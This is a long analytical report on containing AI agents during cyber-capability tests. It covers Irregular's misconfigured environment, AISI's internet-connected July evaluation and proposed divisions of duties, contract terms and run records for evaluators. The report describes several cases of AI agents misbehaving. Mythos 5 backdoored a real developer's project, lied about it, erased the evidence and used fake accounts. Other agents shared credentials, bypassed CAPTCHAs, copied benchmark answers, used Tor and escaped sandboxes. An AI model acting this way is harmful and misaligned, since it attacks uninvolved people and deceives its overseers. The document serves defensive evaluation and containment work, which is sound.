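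The agencies recommend that before restarting agents after an incident, the operator replay what the agent did and verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Anthropic has the transcripts of all seven runs in which Claude broke into real systems, and Irregular has the environment. They could rerun the commands that first connected each model to the internet, substituting harmless destinations for the real ones, and confirm that every connection now fails. This would check only the known routes, so Irregular would still need to search for others.

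## Should a cyber test ever have internet access?

Unlike Irregular, whose environment was online by accident, AISI deliberately connected one of its evaluations to the internet. In July 2026, agents used the connection to target real people.

### AISI's July evaluation

The exercise compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a capable human attacker.

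According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI meant them to attack only the simulated range, but it never told them to stay away from outside services or to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it wasn't clear that earlier models needed such instructions. Some prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it had to leave the intended scope to solve the task. The prompts are only part of the explanation, because agents also went out of scope when they had all the instructions they needed.

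Between July 25 and July 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against comparing the models this way, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

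### The attack on an open-source project

That effort lasted about 34 hours. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a real developer's project on GitHub, a platform where programmers publish and review code. The project's name matched a keyword from the range's fictional setting. This led the agent to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in its record of recent DNS lookups. Neither developer was connected with AISI. The agent planned to put a backdoor in software that one of them maintained, then wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine inside the range. The Hacker News points out that every step of this reasoning was wrong, although the agent carried out the plan skilfully.

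The agent opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code, that combined a working bug fix with a hidden program for installing malware. The agent wrote the program to stay inactive in automated testing systems, where somebody might notice it. If the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have compromised anyone developing the software and, later, anyone who downloaded the finished installer.

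Another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, rewrote the history of its change to erase the evidence, and used a second account to claim it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It also sent messages and files to the maintainers under invented identities, and hid instructions for AI coding tools in a GitHub post. One person who was suspicious of the code ran the malicious script in an isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), shows that this briefly gave the agent access to the environment. The maintainer rejected the change.

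iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that GitHub was probably real. It still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

Agents in other runs used the internet to help one another. One Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub credentials so that other agents attempting the same task could use them, and later left instructions for working together. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that an agent from another developer had left in public. It registered accounts with six providers of domain-name and tunnelling services (which make a private machine reachable from the internet), getting past four CAPTCHAs. It then made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. According to iTnews, this attack failed only because the server used a network port that no real system would query.

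This cooperation is a problem for the results as well as for outsiders. Evaluators normally treat runs as independent attempts, so they count ten successes as the model solving the task ten times. But if agents can leave accounts and advice on a public website, a later run may succeed because of an earlier one, even when the evaluator gives each run a fresh machine.

### How AISI responded

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped all the evaluation runs and isolated the machines involved. AISI also cut off internal access to its most capable models.

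The response to the alert was quick, but the behaviour had started as early as July 25. The alert also depended on the agent doing something conspicuous. If the agent had used only ordinary web traffic, AISI's general monitoring might not have detected the behaviour, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for this evaluation.

AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after the alert, and published its report the next day. Neither AISI's post nor Anthropic's August post gives the date Anthropic learned of the incident. Before publishing, AISI notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind and to contact the users the agents had dealt with. By then AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reported.

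AISI promised tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs evaluations, including extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in the meantime. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work.

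Under the new policy, staff must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations, so it could probably have restricted this one too. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

### The argument for access

An attacker using an AI model would have a search engine, public code for exploiting known weaknesses, and the means to create accounts and write to a company's employees. Testers who leave these out might conclude that a model can't break into a network that it could break into in practice. The developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak.

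According to Bloomberg, AISI and Irregular's Dan Lahav have both argued that the best way to test some models' hacking abilities may be to give them controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. AISI argues that it needs to know the most a model can do, so it should test the model under the conditions a capable attacker would have.

"Controlled" matters here because AISI's July evaluation had no such control. Willison was surprised that AISI had done nothing to restrict the agents' network access. With the classifiers also off, he found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets. AISI concedes much of this in its new policy. Anthropic also allows exceptions to its rule against internet access, so the two organisations now disagree less about whether a test may ever go online than their July practices suggest. How good the controls have to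 be is still an open question.

### How much does access change the results?

No published study from 2026 appears to have tested the same models on the same range with and without internet access. Without such a study, nobody can say how much an offline test understates a model's ability, or whether it understates the strongest models' ability at all.

A result from December is a reason to doubt that these models need the internet for tools. AISI tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models built or repaired their own tools and devised new techniques. An agent that can do this has less need to download tools,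 although downloading them might still save time. Weaker models may depend more on downloads.

Internet access can also make a model look more capable than it is. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment and copied answers to the evaluation from GitHub. A score from a test with internet access may therefore reflect both hacking skill and the ability to find the answers. A study would have to separate the two, for example by using a new cyber range with no published solutions.

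Such a study would be affordable. If internet access raised the share of successful runs from 40% to 60%, an evaluator would need about 97 runs with access and 97 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 194 similar runs would cost about $33,000. The range would have to be of medium difficulty, because a model that succeeds every time offline can't score higher online. It can only succeed faster or more cheaply.

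The online runs would pose the same danger as AISI's. The evaluator could learn much of what it wants to know by comparing a fully offline range with one that has copies of the websites an agent is likely to use. If the copies don't change the scores, being unable to look things up probably isn't what limits the agent.

### The argument against access

The developers whom Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to take part in a security test. AISI could accept risks to its own machines, but not on the developers' behalf. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. Future targets may be less careful.

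The stated boundary also failed. AISI's prompt gave no rules for using the internet, and a clear rule would probably have helped. But the prompt did list the networks in scope, and the agent had no good reason to think that a stranger's GitHub project belonged to one of them.

Later experiments suggest that better information would not have been enough for Mythos 5. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident for AISI using simulated versions of the evaluation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. These problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from several developers.

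How much this matters depends on the model. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Even so, AISI (2026) now accepts that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In *Securing AI testing environments* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), the Australian government's cyber agency similarly warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

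In an open letter, 499 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, ask organisations to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet as an initial default. InfoCom describes this as a call for "airgapping", which strictly means having no outside network connection. An external evaluator usually can't do that, because it has to reach a model on the developer's servers. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler has questioned whether physically separating data centres would be worth the cost, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Blocking every connection except the one to the model is much cheaper and provides most of the protection that outsiders need.

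This is already Anthropic's default for outside partners, with case-by-case exceptions that depend on reliably detecting and halting out-of-scope runs. That condition is sensible, but it sets a high standard. Suppose a monitor had caught 95% of the out-of-scope actions in AISI's evaluation before they took effect, with independent errors, and had ended each run at the first one it caught. There would still have been about a 40% chance that it missed an action in at least one of the 10 runs. A large batch of tests could contain many more than 10 such runs.

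Other testing has moved offline too. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on October 1 without live internet access, which the company says is unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also disabled live web access for its internal evaluations, and that OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. These decisions show that two leading developers think they can learn enough offline for most purposes, but not how much accuracy they have given up.

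### Options between open and closed

#### A list of permitted sites

An allowlist lets agents connect only to destinations the evaluator has approved. Agents could still read documentation and download tools, which was AISI's stated reason for giving them internet access. An allowlist would have blocked Tor, the file-transfer service and the tunnelling providers that AISI's agents used, unless the evaluator had approved them.

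Limiting internet access to permitted services would not necessarily have stopped the worst attack, because many of the tools are on GitHub. An agent that can download code from GitHub can also open accounts there and write to people unless something else prevents it. A permitted service may also have a flaw that lets the agent reach the rest of the internet, as the package service did at OpenAI.

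Evaluators can often install tools beforehand so that agents don't need to download them. On Zero Energy, the agents started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of hacking tools. An evaluator could also add other software that agents have requested in past runs, so the agent would lack only tools that nobody had anticipated.

#### Recorded and simulated copies

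An agent can search and read saved copies of websites without contacting the originals. OpenAI has built what it calls an "offline world" from indexed and cached web pages. An evaluator can remove published solutions from the copies, and scores are easier to compare because every agent sees the same pages.

Simulated sites can respond when an agent tries to register an account or send a message, which recordings mostly can't. *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a synthetic web that Google built to test agents that use its Chrome browser. When an agent visits a familiar address, the sandbox redirects the connection to a local program that imitates the site. Google had found that obviously artificial addresses made models suspect a test. It built the system for ordinary browsing, and a hacking test would need imitations with working logins, realistic software and perhaps simulated people.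 These would be expensive to make, and an agent's skill at attacking an imitation might not match its skill at attacking the original.

Copies protect third parties only while the environment around them stays isolated. When told to attack OpenAI's new offline system, the company's own agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and added checks to its monitoring.

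The more often models encounter convincing copies of GitHub, the more reasonable it becomes for them to suspect that the real GitHub is also a copy. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators who do this can at least catch, before it reaches a live network, a model that uses this suspicion as an excuse.

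#### A filtering proxy

A filtering proxy sits between the agent and the live internet and inspects each request. It could allow searches and page views but refuse logins, uploads and messages. The agent would still get current information from far more sites than an evaluator could copy. The proxy would also have stopped the agent from opening a pull request on GitHub, if all of the agent's traffic had passed through it.

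Reading is not always harmless, though. The address in a request for a web page can contain an attack, and a badly built website may change its data in response. A proxy that only distinguishes reading from writing would let these requests through. The proxy also has to decrypt the agent's web traffic to inspect it, and refuse any traffic it can't decrypt. Finally, someone has to configure it correctly. Help Net Security notes that even on Zero Energy, a router misconfiguration let models reach protected services without first compromising the machines meant to block access. That fault was inside the range, but a similar one in a proxy could expose the internet to the agent.

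#### Human approval

The evaluator could instead hold every outside action until a person approves it. In principle, this lets the agent do more than the other options would, because a reviewer can allow an unusual but harmless request that a fixed rule would block.

The number of requests makes human review difficult. If each of 5,000 runs asked for permission 10 times and a reviewer needed one minute per request, the decisions would take 833 hours. Finishing within three days would require about 12 people reviewing at all times. Rushed reviewers make mistakes, and the agents may be good at exploiting them. The malicious pull request included a real bug fix, and a reviewer who read only the description might have approved it. Waiting for answers also slows the agent down, so its time to finish would no longer indicate how quickly it could attack a company.

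A more basic limit of approval is that the evaluator's staff can't consent on behalf of a website's owner. They can properly approve harmless reading, or actions against systems whose owners have agreed to the test. An evaluator that needs to learn how an agent behaves on the live internet could therefore set up its own accounts, software project and servers there, and allow the agent to write only to those. Even this was probably unnecessary for AISI's July evaluation, since preinstalled tools would have met its stated need for the connection.

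## Which party should be responsible for which control?

Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing with its customers on each challenge's setup. Neither company has published what they agreed before the tests.

Anthropic and Irregular could each have assumed that the other had checked. Anthropic says most of its cyber evaluations are offline and that it tells the model so, which makes the line in the prompt look routine. Irregular had built the environment, so Anthropic could have assumed that Irregular had tested it. Irregular sometimes gives agents controlled internet access and varies the parameters between experiments, so an open connection may not have looked wrong to its engineers. Its technology chief says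 the firm couldn't see Anthropic's instructions, in which case it couldn't have noticed that they ruled out internet access. The prompt would have suited an offline environment and the network setting an online one, so only someone who could see both could have noticed the contradiction.

Anthropic's post also calls the fault a "misconfiguration". In a misunderstanding, the parties have different ideas of what was ordered, whereas in a misconfiguration they agree on the order but somebody sets up the machines wrongly. A written specification can prevent a misunderstanding, but finding a misconfiguration requires a test. OpenAI, whose models had also been told they were offline, mentions only a misconfiguration. Two customers are unlikely to have independently misunderstood their orders in the same way, so a misconfiguration seems more probable, unless Irregular described its service unclearly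 to both.

### How cloud companies divide the work

Cloud providers have a standard answer to this problem, the shared responsibility model. Amazon Web Services, for example, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, while its customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud.

If a company rents a virtual machine from Amazon, Amazon guards the building, maintains the hardware and keeps customers' machines separate from one another. The customer updates the operating system, decides who can log in and sets the firewall rules. By default, a new set of rules blocks all incoming connections and allows all outgoing ones. A customer that wants an offline machine has to block the outgoing connections too, and is responsible if it forgets. Amazon publishes this division in advance, so after a breach it is already clear who was responsible for the firewall.

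An evaluation can borrow cloud computing's written division of duties, but splitting those duties by layer works less well. A cloud customer that misconfigures its firewall mostly endangers its own data, so it has a strong reason to be careful. In an agent test, the customer's model may attack outsiders, whose systems fall outside both parties' layers. Cloud providers' terms of use let them cut off customers whose machines attack other people. That is a closer precedent, because whoever runs the network can stop the traffic regardless of whose software sent it.

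The layers of a test also depend on one another. For example, switching off the classifiers is reasonable only if the network is closed. Each company could do its own part competently and the combination could still be dangerous. Every control therefore needs one owner, who is responsible for getting it right, and one checker from the other company, who makes sure it is safe in combination with the rest of the setup.

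A checker has to examine the control itself. If the owner misses a tenth of its own mistakes and the checker independently misses a tenth of those, one mistake in a hundred gets through. If the checker only reads and signs the owner's description, one in ten still gets through.

### A division of duties

The division proposed below is based on what each party can see and change. It assumes the evaluator runs the sandbox and the model stays on the developer's servers.

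| Control | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and scope | Checks: reads the full text and compares it with the agreed scope | Owns: writes every statement about targets, limits and the network |
| Network policy | Checks: provides the outside server that connection tests try to reach, and reads its log | Owns: sets the block and runs the tests |
| Target names | Checks: searches for the names again before each batch | Owns: chooses names and addresses |
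| Safeguard settings | Owns: decides which safeguards are off, for which runs and until when | Checks: confirms the settings with a trial request and records them |
| Live monitoring | Checks: plants a harmless breach to see whether the alarm works | Owns: compares actions and network traffic with the scope |
| Power to stop | Checks: can cut off the model without asking | Owns: shuts down the machines |
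| Notice to victims | Owns: contacts them and explains what the model did | Checks: compares the developer's list with the network logs |

#### The prompt

The evaluator should be responsible for the prompt because it knows which machines exist and what they can reach. In Irregular's tests, the model apparently had instructions from both companies.

The developer may know best how to prompt its own model, and a badly prompted model will look weaker than it is. The developer can therefore suggest wording about how the model should work, but the evaluator should decide whether to use it. This also protects the result, because a developer that controls the prompt can influence the score. If the developer has confidential instructions that it won't show the evaluator, the test shouldn't start.

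#### The network

The testing firm should be responsible for the network, even though the developer switched off the classifiers and its model would do the damage. The party responsible for a control has to be able to fix it, and the developer can't change a firewall on the testing firm's machines.

The developer can still check the sandbox's network isolation without access to the evaluator's systems. If every machine in the sandbox tries to reach a server that the developer owns, the developer can see whether anything arrives. The evaluator should first send a signal from a machine that is meant to be online, to show that the server is listening. An empty log could also mean that nobody ran the test inside the sandbox, so the harness should record the attempts and their results in the transcript.

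#### Monitoring and stopping

The evaluator should be responsible for the main monitor, and the developer should run a second one on the model's text. The evaluator sees the network traffic and knows which addresses belong to the exercise, and an unexpected connection is a much clearer signal than suspicious reasoning. The model's text passes through the developer's servers, including reasoning that the developer may not show the evaluator. Anthropic said in July that it would expand its continuous monitoring of evaluation transcripts, which could serve as the second monitor.

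Stopping a run is the one control that each party must be able to use without the other. The developer can stop the agent within a turn by refusing its next request to the model, but this doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. Mythos 5's malicious package, for example, would have kept running on other people's computers even if Anthropic had cut the model off. The evaluator is therefore responsible for the complete shutdown, including finding out what the agent has left elsewhere.

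#### Telling the victims

Anthropic took responsibility for notifying the parties affected by the incidents it found in July. Irregular says it ensured that affected parties were notified, and OpenAI also says they were notified, but neither company says who notified them.

Notifying victims is better left to the developer, because its transcripts show what the model copied, changed or deleted, and a victim needs those details to repair the damage. An evaluator might also hesitate to expose a paying customer. However, when several developers use the same environment, each might assume that another has already contacted a victim. Only the evaluator knows about all the developers, so it has to keep the combined list of victims and contact anyone the developers have missed. Irregular wants a framework for sharing transcripts in place before an incident, and the same agreement could also cover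 who contacts whom.

### Rules of engagement

In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The two sides first agree on rules of engagement. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) includes a template for these rules, which both sides sign. The template has sections for the test's assumptions and risks, the systems to test, the addresses the testers will work from, the contacts on each side and the criteria for halting the test.

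The document works because people carry it out. A tester who finds an unlisted machine can call the client and ask whose it is. The tester also knows that the systems are real and that they could lose their career by attacking the wrong one.

The developer and the evaluator could use most of this template, but an agent needs a different version of several parts:

- **Scope.** A person can interpret "the client's web servers". For an agent, the evaluator should turn the scope into a list of addresses and have the network refuse everything else. The agent should also see the scope repeatedly, because reminders lost much of their effect within a few turns in Anthropic's replays.
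- **Assumptions.** "The environment is offline" would be a normal entry in this section. In an agent test, somebody has to prove it before the run.
- **Stop conditions.** Human testers can follow a rule such as "halt if a system becomes unstable". An agent's harness needs events that a program can recognise, such as any connection to a public address.
- **Contacts.** A run can last ten hours or more, so part of it may fall outside working hours. The harness should end the run first and call the contact afterwards.

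The larger difference is who gives permission. In an ordinary penetration test, the target's owner signs the rules. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator owns the fictional target and can permit anything on it. The people who need protection are outsiders whose systems the agent might find by accident. Nobody can ask for their permission in advance, so they depend on the network block.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted

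Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It links this to a "blameless postmortem" culture, in which engineers study how an error got through a system without looking for someone to punish. This is a healthy attitude for a company with its own faults to fix. It also gives Anthropic a reason to check its vendors, with whom it has promised more rigorous assurance work.

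Anthropic's July post lists checks that would have helped but doesn't assign each one to a company. If Anthropic and Irregular both treat every check as their own job, they may harmlessly duplicate some work. But under deadline pressure, each may again rely on the other to do the checks. Anthropic's later requirements for its partners go further by making the partner verify the isolation before every evaluation.

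OpenAI promised on August 4 to review its approach to third-party testing "in the coming weeks". The review was to cover scope, internet access, isolation, how OpenAI identifies higher-risk evaluations, and how the parties notify each other of incidents. OpenAI also planned to bring together national AI institutes, evaluators and other developers. By early December it had apparently not published any findings, though it may have changed its private agreements with testers without announcing the changes.

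OpenAI's September post on outside assessment mostly sets rules for outsiders examining OpenAI, and leaves open who secures a tester's network. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the post names four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which is time to fix findings before publication. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the areas as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents. It also lists principles on agreed requests, proportionate access, transparent methods, the assessors' competence and independence, and responsible publication.

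### Keeping tests on the evaluator's machines

Which party can be responsible for a control also depends on where the test runs. If the evaluator hosts the test, it can give every developer's model the same range and keep the solutions private. An agent that escapes the sandbox is also well separated from the developer's customer data and unreleased models.

The weakness is that the developer can't see most of the environment. It can check the boundary from outside, as proposed in the matrix, but it would still have to trust what the evaluator reports about things like leftover credentials on a target machine.

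### Moving the evaluators into the developer

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to using embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes these evaluators as outsiders who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Anthropic adds that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

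If hacking tests also moved in-house, the developer would own the network and the embedded evaluators would do the checking. One company would then control both the prompt and the machines, which would make them easier to compare, although two teams in one company can also misunderstand each other. The developer would also have more to lose from an escape. In-house hosting did not prevent OpenAI's agents from scanning its research network before the Hugging Face break-in.

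#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

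METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. METR had less freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participants approved any non-public information before METR disclosed it. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less freedom. CNA reports three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

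Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, and Clubic reports that they also shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. The Accenture partnership will test that principle, because Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

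#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't "employee-like". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, who have six weeks with a handful of models on OpenAI's devices. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and workspace. It can ask for more access and publicly report any requests OpenAI refused.

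Apollo has a team of six for four months. Its terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Her objection matters for containment because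 an assessor who saw only approved documents might never learn that on-call staff had advised against stopping an evaluation after an alert, as OpenAI's did in June.

The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident were also short of time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. The article argues that an assessment can't be truly independent if the company approves the researchers and decides what they see. That is too strict as a general rule, since any company would want to vet people who handle unreleased models, but it is a fair criticism of OpenAI's power to refuse access. Disclosing the refusals reduces the harm.

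Neither programme has yet replaced tests like Irregular's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four assessors will study alignment, monitoring and training, and none is assigned to check whether a hacking test is sealed. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would be a particular problem for someone checking a pre-release cyber test, because the model under test would still be internal.

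### Using a government facility

A government institute has no customers to please and can use secret information about real attackers. But it also has its own interests, and may want to keep a finding secret or want its country's companies to do well.

AISI's July evaluation shows that public ownership doesn't make a network safe. The host also had no outside checker. OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI, and nothing in its account suggests that it had noticed anything itself. A second monitor on the model's text might have caught GPT-5.6 Sol registering accounts with outside services. A state institute may be reluctant to let a foreign company inspect its network, but it could accept a monitor that runs on the developer's own servers.

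### Security or independence?

An offline capture-the-flag test still seems best run on the evaluator's machines. The developer can easily check the network boundary, and the evaluator keeps control of the tasks and the scores. Moving the test to the developer's machines would give up some of the evaluator's independence to fix a fault that a connection test could have found.

The case for in-house hosting is stronger when an agent may be able to find unknown flaws in the sandbox. OpenAI can use teams of its strongest models to test its own containment, which a firm of 50 people would struggle to match. But the embedded evaluators would need to see the network rules and alerts, and be free to report publicly if a boundary failed. METR's terms at Anthropic come close to allowing this. OpenAI's published terms do not, so evaluators running a hacking test there would still have to rely on the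 company's own account of whether the test was sealed. A government facility makes most sense for tests that use classified information, which neither a private evaluator nor a developer could normally hold.

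## What should a testing contract let each side inspect and demand?

A company that pays for a security test usually signs a contract for that one job. The contract lists the targets and the conditions for stopping. It also requires the tester to report any leak of the customer's data or passwords, and any unauthorised action by the tester's software. Irregular's fault didn't fit this pattern because it affected an environment that several developers used, and it came to light months after some of their tests had finished.

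Under an ordinary contract, an evaluator that finds an open internet connection during one customer's test may not have to warn its other customers until it knows their models used the connection. Irregular did warn its other customers within days of hearing from Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether it had to, because the contracts aren't public.

The October 2026 SC Media commentary on testing contracts proposes giving customers the right to a record of every run, notice of any material defect in infrastructure their runs used, and, on request, a list of their past runs that used a faulty configuration. It suggests that smaller customers need these rights most, because large AI developers can typically get a direct answer from their evaluators. Anthropic's experience suggests that large developers need them too, since the company found the January incident in its own files.

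### What goes into a run record

The idea comes from software operations, where engineers record which version of a program ran and who changed it so they can trace a failure months later. The commentary lists seven fields for an evaluation.

| Field | What it records | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or harness version | The exact build that ran | Did this run use the faulty build? |
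| Effective network policy | The rules in force on the machines | Could the agent have reached the internet? |
| Target manifest or range | The machines, names and addresses in the exercise | Did a fictional name match a real one? |
| Model and safeguard configuration | The model version and which safeguards were off | Did the test run with fewer safeguards than agreed? |
| Tenancy mode | Whether the run shared machines or services with other customers | Could a fault in a shared service have affected it? |
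| Test dates | When the run started and ended | Was the fault present at the time? |
| Evidence identifier | Where the transcript and logs are | What can investigators still read? |

"Effective" is the most important word in the table because the intended policy was "offline" even for the runs where Claude got online. The harness should therefore read the rules from the network equipment at the start of each run.

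A version number assigned by hand is also unreliable, because an engineer can change a setting and forget to update the number. The harness can instead calculate a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the configuration files. Any change to the files produces a different hash.

The evaluator should keep the full configuration, because nobody knows in advance which setting will turn out to be wrong. A record with only "egress blocked" in it won't help if the fault involves one type of address on one type of machine. The evaluator needs to store each version of the configuration only once, and each run's record can point to the version it used. At 10 kilobytes per record, a million runs would take up only about 10 gigabytes.

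The customer should receive its copy as soon as the run ends, because an evaluator that holds the only copy could lose it or edit it after an incident. If part of the configuration is confidential, the evaluator can keep that file and give the customer its hash. An auditor can later recalculate the hash to check that nobody has altered the file.

### Notice and mapping

The commentary limits the duty to notify so that customers don't hear about every bug. The duty covers material defects in any configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs used, including defects the evaluator found while testing for somebody else. The notice should identify the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and which evidence the evaluator has examined and which it hasn't.

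An evaluator has a reason to interpret "material" in its own favour, so the contract should give examples. An open route to the internet from a supposedly offline environment should count even if no agent used it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls this kind of event a "near-miss", meaning one that stopped short of an incident although somebody could reasonably have foreseen that it might lead to one, or it was about to. If the contract covers near-misses, customers would get a warning before anyone is harmed.

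The evaluator may need weeks to work out the details, so the contract should set a short deadline for a first warning and a longer one for the full notice. Two days seems reasonable for the warning, since Irregular took about that long to tell OpenAI.

Mapping covers the opposite situation, in which a customer asks the evaluator which of its other runs used the same set-up. The customer may have read about a fault at the evaluator or found something odd in a transcript. The contract should also require customers to report such discoveries to the evaluator and let the evaluator share the technical details with other customers. Otherwise, one customer's confidentiality clause could stop the evaluator from warning the rest.

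### A defect found during somebody else's test

Suppose an evaluator did 4,000 runs for customer A in February, 5,000 in April and 3,000 in June. On September 1, while preparing a test for customer B, it discovers that some target machines can reach the internet over IPv6. Its engineers trace the fault to version 12 of the environment, which the evaluator introduced in April and has built on since.

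With run records, the evaluator finds 8,000 of A's runs on version 12 or later. The target manifests show that only 2,500 of those runs included the type of machine with the fault. The records also point to the network logs, which show that 40 of the 2,500 runs connected to a public address. The evaluator can give A all of this within a day.

| What A needs to know | With run records | Without run records |
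|---|---|---|
| Which runs had the fault? | 2,500 of 12,000 | Possibly any of the 12,000, until engineers have matched job times with old change requests and backups |
| Which models ran, with which safeguards off? | Listed in each record | A has to piece this together from its own job history and the evaluator's |
| Did anything reach the internet? | Yes, in 40 runs | A has to scan 12,000 transcripts, and the logs from April may have expired |
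| Did a model attack anyone? | A has to read 40 transcripts | A has to read every transcript that the scan flags |

If each transcript takes two hours to read, A has 80 hours of work, which four people could finish in two and a half working days. Without the records, a scan that flagged 5% of the 12,000 transcripts would leave 600 to read, or 1,200 hours of work. The scan could still miss something, because a program the agent left running in the background might connect to the internet without leaving a trace in the transcript.

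The example assumes that the network logs covered IPv6. If the faulty route also bypassed the equipment that keeps the logs, A would have to scan all 2,500 transcripts, which is still only about a fifth of the original number. The evaluator could tell A that the other 9,500 runs didn't have this particular fault, but not that they were safe in every other way.

### Inspecting the environment

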